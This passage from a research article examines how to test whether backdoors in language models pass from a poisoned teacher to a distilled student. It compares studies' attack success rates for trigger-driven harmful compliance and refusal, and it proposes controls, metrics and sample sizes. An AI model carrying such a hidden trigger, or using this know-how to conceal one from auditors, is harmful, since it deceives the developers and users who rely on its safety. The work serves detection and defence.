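How a tester generates answers can matter as much as how they score them. Mansurov and colleagues took each model's most probable token at every step, which gives one fixed answer per prompt. Sumit and colleagues sampled eight answers to each prompt.

Testing a student by always choosing its most probable token hides a weak tendency to refuse and exaggerates a strong one. Suppose that on every triggered prompt, the student has a 0.3 probability of opening with a refusal and a 0.6 probability of using one particular ordinary opening. Sampling would show about 30% refusals, while always choosing the most probable token would show none. If the refusal's probability rose to 0.5 and the ordinary opening's fell to 0.4, sampling would show about 50% refusals and the other method would show 100%.

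Mansurov and colleagues' test could therefore detect the planted sentence's higher probability after text-only distillation only if a refusal had become the most probable answer.

### How harmful an answer must be

When the target behaviour is compliance with harmful requests, testers must also decide how much compliance counts. Li and colleagues report that the made-up-word backdoor in Llama 2 has an attack success rate of 87.9% with the trigger and 35.4% without it. De Muri and colleagues tested a model from the same collection with the same backdoor and found rates of 23.3% with the trigger and 2.7% without it.

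Even the untampered Llama 2 model received very different scores. In *BackdoorLLM*, Li and colleagues report that it complied with 21% of harmful requests, compared with about 1% in De Muri and colleagues' test. A looser standard in *BackdoorLLM* could explain both gaps. De Muri and colleagues counted only answers that carried out the request in full, while *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026), which builds on *BackdoorLLM*, counts any answer other than a refusal as compliance, even if it is nonsense.

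The test requests also differed. Li and colleagues took theirs from the same collection as the examples used to plant the backdoor, whereas De Muri and colleagues used a separate benchmark. An attack usually works better on requests that resemble its training examples, so scoring may explain only part of the difference in results.

A looser standard would probably have raised De Muri and colleagues' rates for students too, both with and without the trigger. The published figures don't show whether the gap between the two rates would also have grown. Publishing the full distribution of the judge's scores, instead of only the share above a threshold, would let readers check.

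### Four students with the same attack success rate

Suppose four students each comply with 40% of harmful requests that contain the trigger. The table below gives invented compliance rates, in percent, for requests that contain the trigger, a control string or neither. The last column describes a comparison student trained in the same way by a clean teacher.

| What happened | Student: trigger / control / neither | Clean teacher's student: trigger / control / neither |
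|---|---|---|
| Inherited the rule | 40 / 3 / 2 | 2 / 2 / 2 |
| Learned a broader rule | 40 / 38 / 2 | 2 / 2 / 2 |
| Always shows the behaviour | 40 / 40 / 40 | 2 / 2 / 2 |
| Lost its safety training | 40 / 40 / 40 | 40 / 40 / 40 |

The attack success rate is the same in every row. Subtracting the false trigger rate gives 38 points in each of the first two rows and zero in the others. This difference shows that a student reacts to something in the prompt, but not whether it is the trigger. Selectivity separates the first two rows, at 0.37 and 0.02. Neither the difference nor selectivity separates the last two rows, because both students comply regardless of the prompt. Only a comparison with the clean teacher's student shows whether the backdoored teacher passed on the behaviour or distillation itself weakened the student's refusals.

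Sumit and colleagues tested two Llama students trained with LoRA on data that included triggered prompts. Neither student had learned the trigger itself, since both refused slightly more often on control strings than on the trigger. Without the control strings, the 3-billion-parameter student would appear to have a stronger backdoor than the 1-billion-parameter one, because adding the trigger raised their refusal rates by 14 and 6 percentage points respectively. The comparison used a single run of each model.

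A student can also fit more than one case. De Muri and colleagues' Qwen student, for example, probably learned some version of the rule and also lost much of its safety training.

### Building a sound test

A test should give the teacher and the student the same inputs, each with the trigger, with a control string and with neither. Testing the teacher shows whether it had a precise rule for the student to inherit. Some of Sumit and colleagues' Qwen teachers refused on 99% of control strings, so a student that did the same would have copied its teacher faithfully even though it barely distinguished the trigger from control strings. The test should also place the trigger in several positions, because some students respond to it only at the end of a prompt.

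The choice of control strings can decide the result. When Sumit and colleagues used a planted sentence as the trigger, half of their control sentences concerned outside circumstances, like the trigger, and half concerned the form of the answer. The same teachers had a selectivity of 0.17 against the first half and 0.93 against the second, while their students had 0.11 and 0.69. A tester who used only the second kind of control would have thought the rule was precise. Controls should therefore include close variants of the trigger as well as unrelated strings. Sumit and colleagues did not test variants such as the trigger in capitals.

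Selectivity also combines how often a backdoor works with how precisely it works. Sumit and colleagues therefore calculated a ratio as well:

$$R = 1 - \frac{\bar C}{A}$$

where $A$ is the rate on the trigger and $\bar C$ is the average rate on the controls. Their Qwen students trained with the trigger at the end of some prompts had a selectivity of 0.51 and a ratio of 0.54. The French backdoor in Dubiński and colleagues' students had a selectivity of only 0.235 but a ratio of 1, because men's names never set it off. It was weaker but more precise. The ratio becomes unreliable when $A$ is close to zero, so testers should report the underlying rates too.

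#### Comparison students

A clean-teacher student shows what distillation does without a backdoor. Ideally, its teacher would have had the same fine-tuning as the backdoored one, with ordinary answers in place of the poisoned ones, since any fine-tuning can change how a model writes or refuses. The effect of the backdoor is then the difference between the two students' selectivities:

$$D = S_{\text{backdoored}} - S_{\text{clean}}$$

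Suppose a clean teacher's student, which has no backdoor, refuses on the trigger 12% of the time and on the controls 4% of the time. Its selectivity is 0.08. If a backdoored teacher's student has a selectivity of 0.10, only the difference of 0.02 would be attributable to its teacher's backdoor. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) also uses a double difference of this kind, to measure how far a trigger controls compliance. It describes the result from a single student and base model as "triage, not a verdict".

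A no-teacher student is also necessary when some prompts contain the trigger. If none do, it shows only the effect of training on those prompts, and the clean-teacher student is the better comparison.

Researchers who have trained students from teachers with different triggers can add another control with little extra work by testing every student on every teacher's trigger. A student that inherited a particular rule should refuse on its own teacher's trigger and answer normally on the others. Mansurov and colleagues trained students from teachers with four different triggers but report each student's results only on its own teacher's trigger. Testing each student on the other three would show whether the 41.5% reflects refusals triggered by one specific word or by odd strings in general.

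#### Prompts and training runs

Detecting a small difference takes many prompts. A tester needs roughly 770 separate prompts in each condition to tell a rate of 3% from one of 1% four times out of five, at the usual 5% significance level. Mansurov and colleagues' results imply that they used about 200, and De Muri and colleagues used 300 to test harmful compliance, so neither study could rule out a very weak backdoor.

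Several answers to one prompt are only a partial substitute for more prompts, because they tend to resemble one another. If $m$ prompts receive $k$ answers each and the correlation between answers to the same prompt is $\rho$, the effective number of answers is

$$\frac{mk}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

Sumit and colleagues collected eight answers to each of 120 instructions, or 960 answers per condition. If answers to the same instruction had a correlation of 0.5, the 960 would be worth only about 213 independent answers. The researchers allowed for this by resampling whole instructions when they calculated their margins of error.

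Testing on more prompts does not measure chance differences between training runs. Sumit and colleagues trained three students from the same Qwen teacher, changing only which prompts carried the trigger and the order of training. The students' selectivities were 0.45, 0.66 and 0.42. Someone who trained only the second student would have reported a considerably stronger backdoor. Separating these sources of variation requires several teachers and several students per teacher.

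The test should use both exact and judged scoring. A high exact score shows that the student learned the planted wording, while a high judged score with a low exact one shows that it learned something looser. Judging the answers of Sumit and colleagues' trigger-free students could settle part of the original disagreement. If the judge found more refusals on the trigger than on the controls, exact matching had hidden a transferred rule. If it found few refusals of any kind, the disagreement would have to come from how the two groups trained their models.

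### Testing without knowing the trigger

Most of these comparisons require the trigger, which a developer who unknowingly distils a backdoored teacher does not have. The developer can still measure how often the student refuses ordinary requests, complies with harmful ones or does anything else unexpected. Comparing those rates with the rates for a clean teacher's student would reveal behaviour that does not depend on the trigger. But normal results cannot rule out a backdoor, since the backdoored teacher's student may even appear safer than the clean teacher's student.

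The developer can also add arbitrary strings to prompts and look for changes. This would easily expose a broad rule, such as the one in the Qwen students that refused on 44% of control strings at the end of a prompt. A precise rule is much harder to find, though a developer could still try all 676 pairs of lower-case letters in two positions on ten prompts, which would take 13,520 answers. But 10,000 common words form about 170 billion sets of three. The developer would also have to recognise the target behaviour, which is easy for a switch to French but difficult for a subtle flaw in code.

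The developer can test the distillation process directly by planting a harmless backdoor with a known trigger in a copy of the teacher, distilling that copy with the usual prompts and settings, and running the full set of comparisons on the student. If the known backdoor transfers, an unknown one might too, but a failure to transfer is evidence only about backdoors of that kind.

The harmless target should not always be a refusal, because refusal backdoors can be unusually easy to remove. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored Llama 2 models on 100 clean examples, the average attack success rate for refusal fell from 84% to 38%. For harmful compliance, their table of defences shows a fall from 96% to 84%, but the 96% may be a mistake, because all five starting rates in that column are identical to the paper's results for a different task, sentiment classification. The paper's main results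 give an average of 84% for harmful compliance before any defence. If that figure is correct, the fine-tuning had practically no effect on harmful compliance.
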